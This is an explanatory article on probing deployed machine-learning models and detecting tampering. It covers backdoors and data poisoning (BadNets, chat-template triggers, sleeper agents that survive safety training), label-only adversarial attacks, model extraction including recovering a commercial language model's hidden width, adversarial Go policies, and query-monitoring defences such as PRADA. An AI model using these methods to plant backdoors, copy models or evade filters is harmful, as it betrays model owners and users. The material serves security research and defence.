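# Probing deployed machine-learning models and detecting whether a model has been tampered with

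## What it means to probe a model and to tamper with one

Probing a machine-learning model means sending it inputs and studying the outputs to work out how it behaves. Tampering with a model means making unauthorised changes to its training data, its weights, the files distributed with it or the copy that a server runs. Attackers do both. Auditors and customers also probe models, often because they suspect tampering and have no other way to check. For example, a bank may buy a credit-scoring model, or a researcher may pay for answers from a remote language model. Neither built the model, and ordinary testing mostly shows them how it behaves on ordinary inputs.

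### Models as functions

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of answers. Take a loan model with two inputs, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars. It computes

score = income − 2 × debt − 20

and approves the loan if the score is zero or more. On a chart of income against debt, the line income = 20 + 2 × debt separates approvals from refusals. That line is the model's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one to another. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 16 scores −2 and just misses. An income of 52 would have been enough.

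Someone who cannot see the formula can still recover it. If they hold debt at 10 and raise the income, the answer changes at 40. With debt at 16, it changes at 52. Those two points are enough to determine the boundary if they have guessed correctly that it is a straight line. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) makes the general point that a person who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes, while a person who knows nothing about the type of boundary may need a number proportional to the size of the input space.

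A neural network is the same kind of object with far more numbers. An image classifier takes pixel values and passes them through layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives a probability for each class, and the most probable class becomes the label. The weights and constants are the model's parameters, and the intermediate results are its activations. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the network's outputs on labelled examples as close as possible to the labels. This determines the boundary between classes without anyone specifying it, and with thousands of inputs the boundary can't be drawn.

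A language model maps a piece of text to a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After "The capital of France is", it might put 0.95 on "Paris" and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. Software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An untouched model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt, so one odd answer shows very little. For this reason, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as a probability distribution over outputs y given a prompt x, and an honest provider as one whose actual distribution equals the advertised one on the prompts that users send. Language models also have decision boundaries, for instance between prompts that they refuse and prompts that they answer, but the probabilities can shift gradually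 across such a boundary.

### Flaws found and flaws planted

Barreno and colleagues divided attacks on learning systems into causative attacks, which influence the training data, and exploratory attacks, which extract information through probing or offline analysis without affecting training. People still confuse the two, partly because their results can look the same.

Suppose the refused applicant above moves 1,000 dollars of debt to a relative and gets approved. This small change to the input makes the bank's model give the wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and it requires no tampering with the model. Now suppose the contractor who trained the model secretly added invented past loans to the training data, all with incomes ending in 777 and all marked as repaid. Unlike the simple formula, a neural network could learn this pattern and might then approve anyone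 whose stated income ends in 777. This planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and it appears only when a trigger, here the digits 777, is present. If the last three digits of real incomes are evenly spread, a check against 1,000 past applicants would hit the trigger about once.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in a language model as a function with two branches. If the prompt contains the trigger, the output comes from a target distribution that the attacker chose. Otherwise, it comes from the model's baseline distribution.

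Tests do not cleanly separate flaws that an attacker planted in a model from flaws that an attacker merely found, although the two are distinct in principle. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection, describes adversarial examples and backdoors as behaviourally very similar, because in both cases a patch on an image makes a classifier fail. A badly trained network that keeps getting one class wrong can also be mistaken for a backdoored one. The programme's test team tried to keep these cases apart by training models that were accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major problem. Models that nobody has tampered with also learn accidental shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit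 some of these much like a deliberate trigger. Strange behaviour is therefore a reason to suspect tampering, but not proof of it.

### Early work

The field grew out of work on spam filters and intrusion detectors. By 2006, researchers had already shown how to reverse-engineer simple spam filters. That year, Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning can be secure. They supplied a common vocabulary and suggested some defences, which they labelled speculative. One was to watch for a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary, which could reveal systematic probing.

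They also calculated exactly how many points an attacker needs for one training attack. The target is an anomaly detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its past data, accepts everything inside as normal, and retrains on what it has accepted. An attacker can drag the sphere towards a chosen point by placing data on its edge. If the detector starts with N honest points and the attacker supplies everything afterwards, moving the centre by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) points. With 1,000 honest points, a shift of three radii takes about 19,000 points, but a shift of a tenth of a radius takes only about 105.

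*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The target was a system that generated signatures for computer worms. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* later extended poisoning from simple anomaly detectors to a standard type of classifier. It assumed the worst case, in which the attacker knows both the algorithm and the training data.

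Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced backdoors in neural networks in *BadNets*. Training had become so expensive that many users sent it to a cloud service or downloaded a finished network, and *BadNets* examined what a dishonest supplier could do. In the first test, on a network that reads handwritten digits, they copied some training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels and retrained the network. They repeated this for all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On images with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91% of the time.

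In the better-known test, Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in networks that classify US traffic signs. They used three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. Each altered network read more than 90% of stop signs marked with its trigger as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the unaltered network, 89.3% with the square backdoor, 87.1% with the bomb and 90.2% with the flower, so the bomb backdoor lowered accuracy slightly and the other two barely changed it. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

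A buyer who measures accuracy on held-out examples will miss a backdoor, because those examples contain no triggers. Retraining did not reliably remove it. A backdoored US network retrained on Swedish signs scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly above an untampered network's 72.7%. On images with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the untampered network. The backdoor did leave a trace in the traffic-sign networks, where groups of neurons in a late layer fired only when the trigger was present. Later research moved to language models, including "sleeper agents", whose planted behaviour survives standard safety training.

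### From data collection to serving

Tampering can start before a model is trained, through data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training examples to change what the model learns. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, which standard accuracy figures usually reveal, from poisoning that changes the answers on a few chosen inputs and from backdoor poisoning. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning only 0.1% of a language model's initial training data had effects that outlasted later safety training for three of the four goals tested.

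Anyone who holds the finished weights can edit the parameters directly, without altering the training data. In one method that Reese and colleagues review, 15 clean examples and their triggered counterparts were enough to plant backdoors in language models, often with success rates near 100%. An attacker can also alter the network's architecture, but most models follow published designs, so a buyer who compares the model with its published design has a fair chance of noticing the change.

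A model's packaging can also be tampered with. An open language model usually comes with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text format the model expects. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that an altered template can add hidden instructions whenever a trigger phrase appears. Across eighteen models, the trigger cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable loss on other prompts. The attack leaves the weights unchanged, so inspecting them alone would not detect it.

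A provider can serve a different model from the one it advertises. According to Cai and colleagues, likely substitutes are a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy with less precise weights, a fine-tuned variant, or a model from another family. The obvious motive is to save money, though a provider may also reroute requests because a server is busy. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model endpoints sold by three unofficial resellers, and 11 endpoints failed a check that compares a model's answers with the known response patterns of named models. The check gives probabilistic evidence about which model was running and does not establish what the seller intended.

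Adversarial examples belong to the last stage, when an attacker sends an input to a model already in service. They are often crude. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing an optimal change. A backdoor attack also needs action at this stage, because someone or something has to supply the trigger.

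### What the tester can see

Which of these a tester can detect depends on access. With query access, or black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. With weight access, or white-box access, the tester can read the parameters and internal activations. Sources define these categories slightly differently. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) class token probabilities as "grey-box" information and put training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box". Vassilev and colleagues count confidence scores as black-box information, and their white-box attacker also knows the training data.

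A score reveals more than a label. In the loan example, the label "refused" gives only the decision, while a score of −2 also shows how far away the boundary is. Providers decide how much to reveal, and four of the eleven language-model services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 returned no token probabilities.

| What the tester has | Detection it permits |
|---|---|
| Labels or text only | Behavioural tests; comparison of answers with a reference model's |
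| Scores or token probabilities | Closer comparison of the served model with the promised one |
| Weights and accompanying files | Trigger reconstruction; weight and activation analysis; inspection of templates |
| Training data | Search for poisoned examples |
| Weights plus a reference model | Direct comparison of parameters and files |

A reference model is a copy known to be clean, and having one makes tampering much easier to detect. Reese and colleagues report that backdoors were significantly easier to find in models fine-tuned from a known source, because an analyst could focus on what had changed. Models trained from scratch start from different random weights, so they have no such baseline to subtract.

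Auditors disagree about how useful query access is. Casper and colleagues argue that it is unreliable for finding backdoors, because testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the necessary minimum, because the answers show how the actual system behaves in practice. A query passes through the template and the server as well as the weights, so it can expose tampering that an inspection of the weights would miss, but only if the tester sends an input that triggers it.

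### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. For example, suppose the trigger is an income ending in 777. If adding it makes the model approve 190 of 200 loan applications it would otherwise reject, the attack success rate is 95%.

Most tampering detectors give each model a suspicion score, and an analyst flags every model that scores above some threshold. Suppose four tampered models score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.55, the detector flags three of the four tampered models, so its power, or detection rate, is 75%. It also flags one of the five clean models, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises the power to 100% and the false positive rate to 60%. Judging a detector requires both rates, because one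 that flags every model has 100% power but also a 100% false positive rate.

ROC-AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one tampered and one clean model, and the tampered model scores higher in 16, which gives 0.8. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI adopted this measure because its earlier one heavily penalised confident mistakes, and teams were spending their time adjusting their stated probabilities.

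ROC-AUC does not reflect how rare tampering is. If 10 models in a repository of 10,000 had a backdoor, the detector above would catch seven or eight of them at the 0.55 threshold and wrongly flag about 2,000 clean ones.

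## How an outsider maps a model by querying it

A tester can find a point on a decision boundary by bisection, starting from any two inputs with different labels. The tester queries the midpoint between them, keeps the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeats. Suppose that, for applicants with a debt of 16, the loan model refuses an income of 40 and approves an income of 72. It then approves 56, refuses 48, approves 52 and refuses 50, so after four queries the boundary lies between 50 and 52. Ten queries divide the original gap by 2^10 = 1,024, leaving about 31 dollars of income.

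Bisection works just as well between two photographs, because the midpoint is the pixel-by-pixel average of the two images. But it finds only one point on the boundary, along the line between them. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers, and the boundary may be close to it in some directions and far in others. An attacker wants the direction in which the boundary is closest, because that gives the smallest change that alters the answer. Auditors use similar probes to look for unfair treatment.

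### Linear models

For a linear model such as the loan formula, bisection is almost all an attacker needs. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who can send messages to a filter and see which ones it blocks. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one accepted message. Every change to the ideal sales pitch weakens it, so the spammer wants the least weakened version that gets through. Finding that version takes less knowledge than mapping the whole boundary.

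For numerical features, their algorithm changes the blocked input into the accepted one, one feature at a time. The label must flip at some step, and the feature changed at that step must have a non-zero weight. Bisecting along this feature finds an accepted input almost exactly on the boundary. The algorithm then moves this feature one unit further into the accepted region and measures how far each other feature must move to flip the label. Suppose it reaches the loan model's boundary at an income of 52 and a debt of 16. It raises the income to 53 and finds that the model rejects the input once the debt rises by more than 0.5. A unit of debt therefore counts twice as much as a unit of income, in the opposite direction.

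Once the attacker knows the relative weights, the lowest-cost change alters only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that the number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The change the attacker finds has a cost of at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any margin ε the attacker chooses.

Many spam filters use yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears, and bisection doesn't work on these. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. But the spammer doesn't need to know this. If every change counts equally, the spammer can start from an accepted message and repeatedly undo one change, or replace two changes with a different one, as long as the message still gets through. The resulting message has at most twice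 the minimum number of changes, and finding it also takes polynomially many queries.

These guarantees depend on the shape of the boundary. If a filter accepted only two exact messages, a spammer who knew one could find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of messages. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extended the linear result to classifiers in which one of the two classes forms a convex region, with no dents or holes. Neural networks don't necessarily have boundaries of this kind, and attacks on them rely on search.

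### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the first effective label-only attack on large image classifiers. The Boundary Attack starts from random noise that the model labels differently from the original image, then moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Each step moves in a random direction at a constant distance from the original, then slightly closer to it. If the label is still wrong, the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise, it returns to the previous image and tries another direction.

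The attack also adjusts its step size. Close up, a smooth boundary looks flat, so about half of short random sideways steps stay on the wrong-label side. If far fewer than half do, the steps are too long for the boundary's local curve, and the attack shortens them.

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's output labels, with attacks that read the model's weights and compute gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input number. On ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the Boundary Attack's median squared change per input value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. This was about as small as the changes made by two gradient-based attacks, DeepFool (0.75 × 10⁻⁷) and Carlini & Wagner (2.2 × 10⁻⁷). But the Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image before it stopped improving, while DeepFool needed 44 passes through the network. Far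 fewer queries were enough to make the change too small for people to notice. In one example, about 10,000 queries turned a photograph of a Dalmatian into an obvious picture of a cat, which the network still labelled as a Dalmatian.

The researchers also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one trained to recognise more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the name with the highest score. These models were harder to fool than the research networks. For a few images, including the Shell and SAP logos, the squared change was again around 10⁻⁷. For most it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², at least 10,000 times larger, and some images had slightly visible noise. Brendel and colleagues chose the images themselves and gave no success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work on a commercial service, but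 not how often it does.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack throws away every step that lands on the correct-label side, although those answers also carry information about where the boundary runs. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made use of them. Each round of HopSkipJump begins with a bisection between the current altered image and the original, which gives a point x very near the boundary. The attack then draws B random directions u, each of length 1, and queries x + δu for each of them, where δ is a very small distance. It records φ = +1 if the label there is wrong and φ = −1 if it is right, and computes

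g = (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δu) u

The outsider averages the directions after reversing those that lead out of the wrong-label region. Every term then points at least partly into the region, and the sideways parts tend to cancel, so the average is roughly perpendicular to the boundary.

For the loan model, +1 now stands for approval and −1 for refusal. From the boundary point with an income of 52 and a debt of 16, an outsider tries four directions: more income, less income, more debt and less debt. The model approves more income and less debt, and refuses the other two. Multiplying each direction by its answer and averaging the results gives ¼[(1, 0) + (1, 0) + (0, −1) + (0, −1)] = (0.5, −0.5), which means raising income and cutting debt by equal amounts. The true direction is (1, −2), about 18 degrees away. An average over many random directions would come closer.

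HopSkipJump then moves along g, halving the step until the label is wrong, and starts the next round with another bisection. Each round needs the bisection because the estimate is reliable only near the boundary. Far from it, all the labels agree and the average is only noise. Chen and colleagues proved that, for a point on the boundary, the expected estimate approaches the true direction as δ shrinks. They used 100 directions in the first round and more in later ones.

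They compared the two attacks on a ResNet-50, using 100 photographs. The table gives the median result, measured as the typical (root-mean-square) change in each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 21 | 1.5 |
| 20,000 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

These figures are for attacks that accept any wrong label. Forcing one particular wrong label is much harder. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump still changed each colour value by about 7.

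### What a score adds

An attacker who can see scores can measure the slope anywhere. At a debt of 16, the loan model gives a score of −2 for an income of 50 and −1 for an income of 51, so each unit of income adds 1. A label-only attacker would see "refused" both times and learn nothing about the slope. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out that labels typically change only near the boundary, and that a label-only attack has to keep its search inside this narrow region.

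Score-based attacks estimate the gradient from small differences between scores, which makes them easier to disrupt. Brendel and colleagues note that random variation inside the model can mask these differences, and that some training methods leave the scores almost constant around each example. A provider can also return only labels, which makes the search harder but does not prevent it, as the label-only attacks above show.

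### How query costs fell

Many later attacks limit the largest change to any single colour value, for instance to 5% of its range. Under such a limit, the most effective change usually moves every value up or down by the full amount allowed, so the attacker only has to search through patterns of plus and minus signs. RayS, a method from 2020, begins with all plus signs. It flips the signs in one half of the image, then in the other half, then in each quarter, and so on. It keeps a flip whenever this shortens the distance to the boundary, which it measures by bisection, using about ten queries each time.

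Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) realised in *ADBA* that the exact distances are unnecessary. Their attack applies two candidate patterns at the same strength. If only one changes the label, its boundary is closer. If both do, the attack tries again at a lower strength, and if neither does, at a higher one. Suppose each pattern has a chance a of changing the label at the chosen strength, independently of the other. Then exactly one does so with probability 2a(1 − a), which peaks at ½ when a = ½. The best strength is therefore the median boundary distance. At that strength a comparison takes two attempts on average, each with two queries, for a total of four. On six image networks, the measured average was between 3.4 and 3.9 queries.

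The tests used 1,000 images per network, with a 5% limit and at most 10,000 queries per image. The version of ADBA that uses the median fooled every network on at least 99.3% of images. It needed a median of 115 to 273 queries, depending on the network, compared with 295 to 721 for RayS. ADBA's averages were higher, from 198 to 686, because some images took many more queries than others.

In the same experiment, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 12.7% of images against ResNet-50. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that, after 5,000 queries, the median image on a ResNet-50 needed a change of only 1.7% of the colour range. The two groups may have used different weights or settings. The comparison with RayS, which succeeded on nearly every image, is a safer measure of ADBA's improvement.

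| Attack on a ResNet-50 | Queries per image | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, 2017 | about 1,200,000 on average | no further improvement |
| HopSkipJump, 2019 | 10,000–15,000 | change about as small as in targeted attacks that use the weights |
| RayS, 2020 | 1,244 on average, median 721 | every colour value within 5% |
| ADBA with median, 2024 | 686 on average, median 273 | every colour value within 5% |

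This fall in queries is partly due to an easier stopping point, since the later attacks stop as soon as the change is small enough. The practical difference is still large. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image-recognition service accepted in 2019, 1.2 million queries take about eleven hours and 273 take nine seconds. A shorter attack also leaves fewer queries for a monitoring operator to notice.

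Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, aim to use fewer than 100 queries. With so few, an attack has little chance to recover from a bad start, and earlier methods usually started from random noise or from all plus signs. Liu and colleagues derive the first pattern from the frequencies in the image, which uses no queries, and then flip coherent regions instead of equal blocks. They report higher success than earlier label-only attacks when queries are limited, including on commercial services.

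Their theory also shows why blind guessing fails. For a colour image of only 32 × 32 pixels, their guarantee requires about 15 trillion random sign patterns, even under favourable assumptions, to give an attacker a 50% chance of finding one whose alignment with the gradient is just 0.1, where 1 is perfect. But the attacker doesn't need to match the gradient's sign everywhere. In earlier score-based experiments that they cite, attacks fooled models more than 70% of the time after recovering the signs of only the largest 20–30% of the gradient's components.

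### Copying a model

An attacker who expects to need many adversarial examples may prefer to copy the model once and experiment on the copy. Building a copy from a model's answers is called model extraction, and the copy is called a surrogate model. Extraction also lets a customer avoid paying for further queries.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that an outsider can map a model with little querying when the service returns probabilities. Logistic regression, a common classifier, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, and converts the total t into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Anyone who sees p can recover t, called the logit, because t = log(p/(1 − p)).

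Take a model with two inputs, weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5, all unknown to the attacker. Three queries reveal everything:

| Input | Probability returned | Logit | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | the bias is 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and each query supplies one linear equation, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough. The amount of training data doesn't affect this number. For the two-class logistic models that Tramèr and colleagues trained on public data, extraction took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input. At Google's prices, the attack would have cost less than ten cents.

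They also ran the attack on live services, against models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, copying a classifier of handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Another service, BigML, offered decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests. A tree's confidence scores do not vary smoothly with the input, so the equations do not apply. But the score often identifies the branch where an input ended up, and changing one feature at a time shows which tests lead there. Copying two trees took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four models copied from the commercial services matched their targets on every tested input.

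Small neural networks needed more queries because their equations can't be solved directly, so the attacker has to train a copy on the model's answers instead. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 2,225 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. When the attacker saw only labels, without probabilities, extraction took up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs for several types of model.

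Copying a model can also expose its training data. An earlier attack could reconstruct recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, but it needed about 800,000 queries to do this for all 40 people in the data. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries and then reconstructed the faces from the copy, which took about a twentieth as many queries.

### What a language model's outputs reveal about its size

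A large language model has far too many parameters to copy in full this way, but an outsider can still learn exact facts about its structure from its outputs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the hidden width of several commercial models, which is the number of values the model passes to its last layer. The last layer multiplies these values by a matrix to get one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. For instance, one open model has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

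The outputs therefore cannot vary freely. Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and its last layer turns hidden values (a, b) into the logits (a, b, a + b, 2a − b). A prompt with hidden values (1, 0) gives (1, 0, 1, 2), and one with (0, 1) gives (0, 1, 1, −1). A third prompt, with (2, 3), gives (2, 3, 5, 1), which is twice the first output plus three times the second. However many prompts the attacker sends, only two of the outputs are independent. If the outputs are the rows of a matrix, the number of independent rows is the matrix's rank, which here equals the hidden width.

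The attacker collects logits for more prompts than the suspected width. Rounding errors make every row look slightly independent of the others, so the attacker computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop in them. The estimate was within one of the true width for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the attack found 757 instead of 768. Carlini and colleagues traced this to the model itself, which effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

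Commercial services did not return full sets of logits, but some returned probabilities for the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower the chance of chosen tokens. Together, these features were enough to reconstruct the full set. For less than 20 dollars, the researchers extracted the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to an unknown mathematical transformation, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under 200 dollars and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than 2,000 dollars.

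The last layer is a small part of a model, and nobody could run a copy from it alone. But the width gives a clue to the total number of parameters, which companies often keep secret. OpenAI approved the extraction in advance and helped confirm the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes perturbing the logits so that an attacker can't estimate the rank. The perturbation has to be small enough to leave the model useful.

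### Why flaws transfer

A surrogate is useful to an attacker because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model also fools another. They transfer from a close copy because its decision boundary lies near the target's. Suppose a surrogate of the loan model puts the boundary at an income of 51.96 for a debt of 16, and the true boundary is at 52. An income of 51.97 would pass on the surrogate and fail on the real model, but an attacker who adds a small margin and submits 52.5 will pass on both. The attacker can make thousands of attempts on the surrogate, with full access to its weights, and send the target only the final input.

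Transfer also happens between models that aren't copies of each other. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns, including accidental shortcuts, and their decision boundaries can have weak points in the same places. Brendel and colleagues cite an experiment in which adversarial examples built using several networks at once fooled a separate target up to 100% of the time in some settings.

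Transfer is unreliable, however. According to Liu and colleagues, surrogate-based attacks do much worse when the surrogate's architecture or type of training data differs from the target's. A defender can also train the target on adversarial examples from other networks, which worked against nearly every attack entered in a 2017 competition. Some attackers therefore use a surrogate to make a first guess, then refine it by querying the target.

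### Attacks on products and on a Go program

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes two cases from 2019 in which security researchers got past commercial products. In the first, they built a surrogate of Proofpoint's email filter from the scores the filter attached to messages, and used it to write emails that the real filter let through. In the second, researchers found a fixed string of text that, when appended to malicious files, made Cylance's malware detector pass them. Automated searches can also find prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards, although *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that further training made such searches much less successful against two open models.

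The most thoroughly studied case comes from the board game Go, in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its neural network on any position and see the outputs, but did not use its weights. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, by having it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves.

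KataGo normally explores possible continuations before each move, and the amount of search is measured in visits. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then added a rule that blocked these passes and trained another adversary.

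The second adversary exploited a different weakness by leading KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then capturing the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when it used 4,096 visits, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched version at ten million visits, the adversary still won 72% of games. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Both adversaries lost to human amateurs, so they had found specific weaknesses rather than learned to play Go well. The ring attack also worked against other strong Go programs that the adversary had never played against, and human experts learned to use it.

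KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the program's training, at first in 0.08% of its practice games and later in a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo of December 2023 never lost to the original ring adversary, but new adversaries trained against the defended program beat it. One of them won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The website also reports that another won 56% at 65,536 visits against a stronger version from May 2024.

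For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it even at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made some attacks harder when KataGo had more time to search.

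The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a picture of the board from small neighbouring patches, with a transformer, the design behind most language models. If the convolutional design had caused the weakness, the new program should not have had it. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the original adversary could beat the transformer version when that version searched little, and that a retrained adversary could beat it when it searched more. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from how Go programs learn. A program that practises only against itself may rarely meet the positions it misjudges.

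## How operators spot hostile querying

An operator who looks at one query at a time can rarely tell an attacker from a customer. For example, each application in a bisection of the loan model looks ordinary, and only the sequence shows that someone is closing in on the decision boundary. Stateful defences record past queries and search them for patterns like this.

Attacks on image classifiers leave a similar trail, because an attacker who wants a barely visible change has to submit many nearly identical images. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that consecutive queries in such attacks were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs. Copying a classifier leaves a different trail, because the copier has to cover the range of inputs the model handles and usually has too few real examples. Many copiers therefore make synthetic examples by shifting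 earlier ones a fixed distance, which produces unnatural spacing.

### Distances between one client's queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) detects attempts to copy a model. It relies on the fact that distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. For each new query, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest stored query from the same client that received the same label, and adds this distance to the client's list. To save memory, it stores the query itself only if it is far enough from those already stored.

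Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA drops extreme values and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in increasing order, x̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ reflect how a sorted sample from a bell curve is spaced. W is close to 1 if the distances fit a bell curve and lower if they don't. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ.

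PRADA needs more than five distances, but five are enough to show how W is calculated. The constants for five values are −0.665, −0.241, 0, 0.241 and 0.665. An honest client's distances of 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12 give a W of almost exactly 1. A copier who has moved four queries by a fixed step might produce distances of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 12, for a W of 0.55.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two networks, using simulated honest clients that each sent about 6,000 images. They counted a false positive whenever a block of 50 honest queries set off an alarm. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, PRADA produced no false positives with a threshold of 0.96. At that threshold, it caught two copying attacks after 120 and 130 queries, soon after they used up their 100 real images and switched to synthetic ones. A third attack sent 5,000 random images first, and PRADA caught it after 5,560 queries.

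PRADA had more trouble with traffic signs. With the threshold δ at 0.87, it had no false positives but missed one of four attacks. Raising δ to 0.94 caught all four, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. That rate excludes cars that send 30 successive pictures of each sign as they approach. These cars are honest clients, but they set off many false alarms at the higher threshold. If alarms were independent, a rate of 0.1% per block would mean that about 11% of honest clients sending 6,000 queries trigger at least one.

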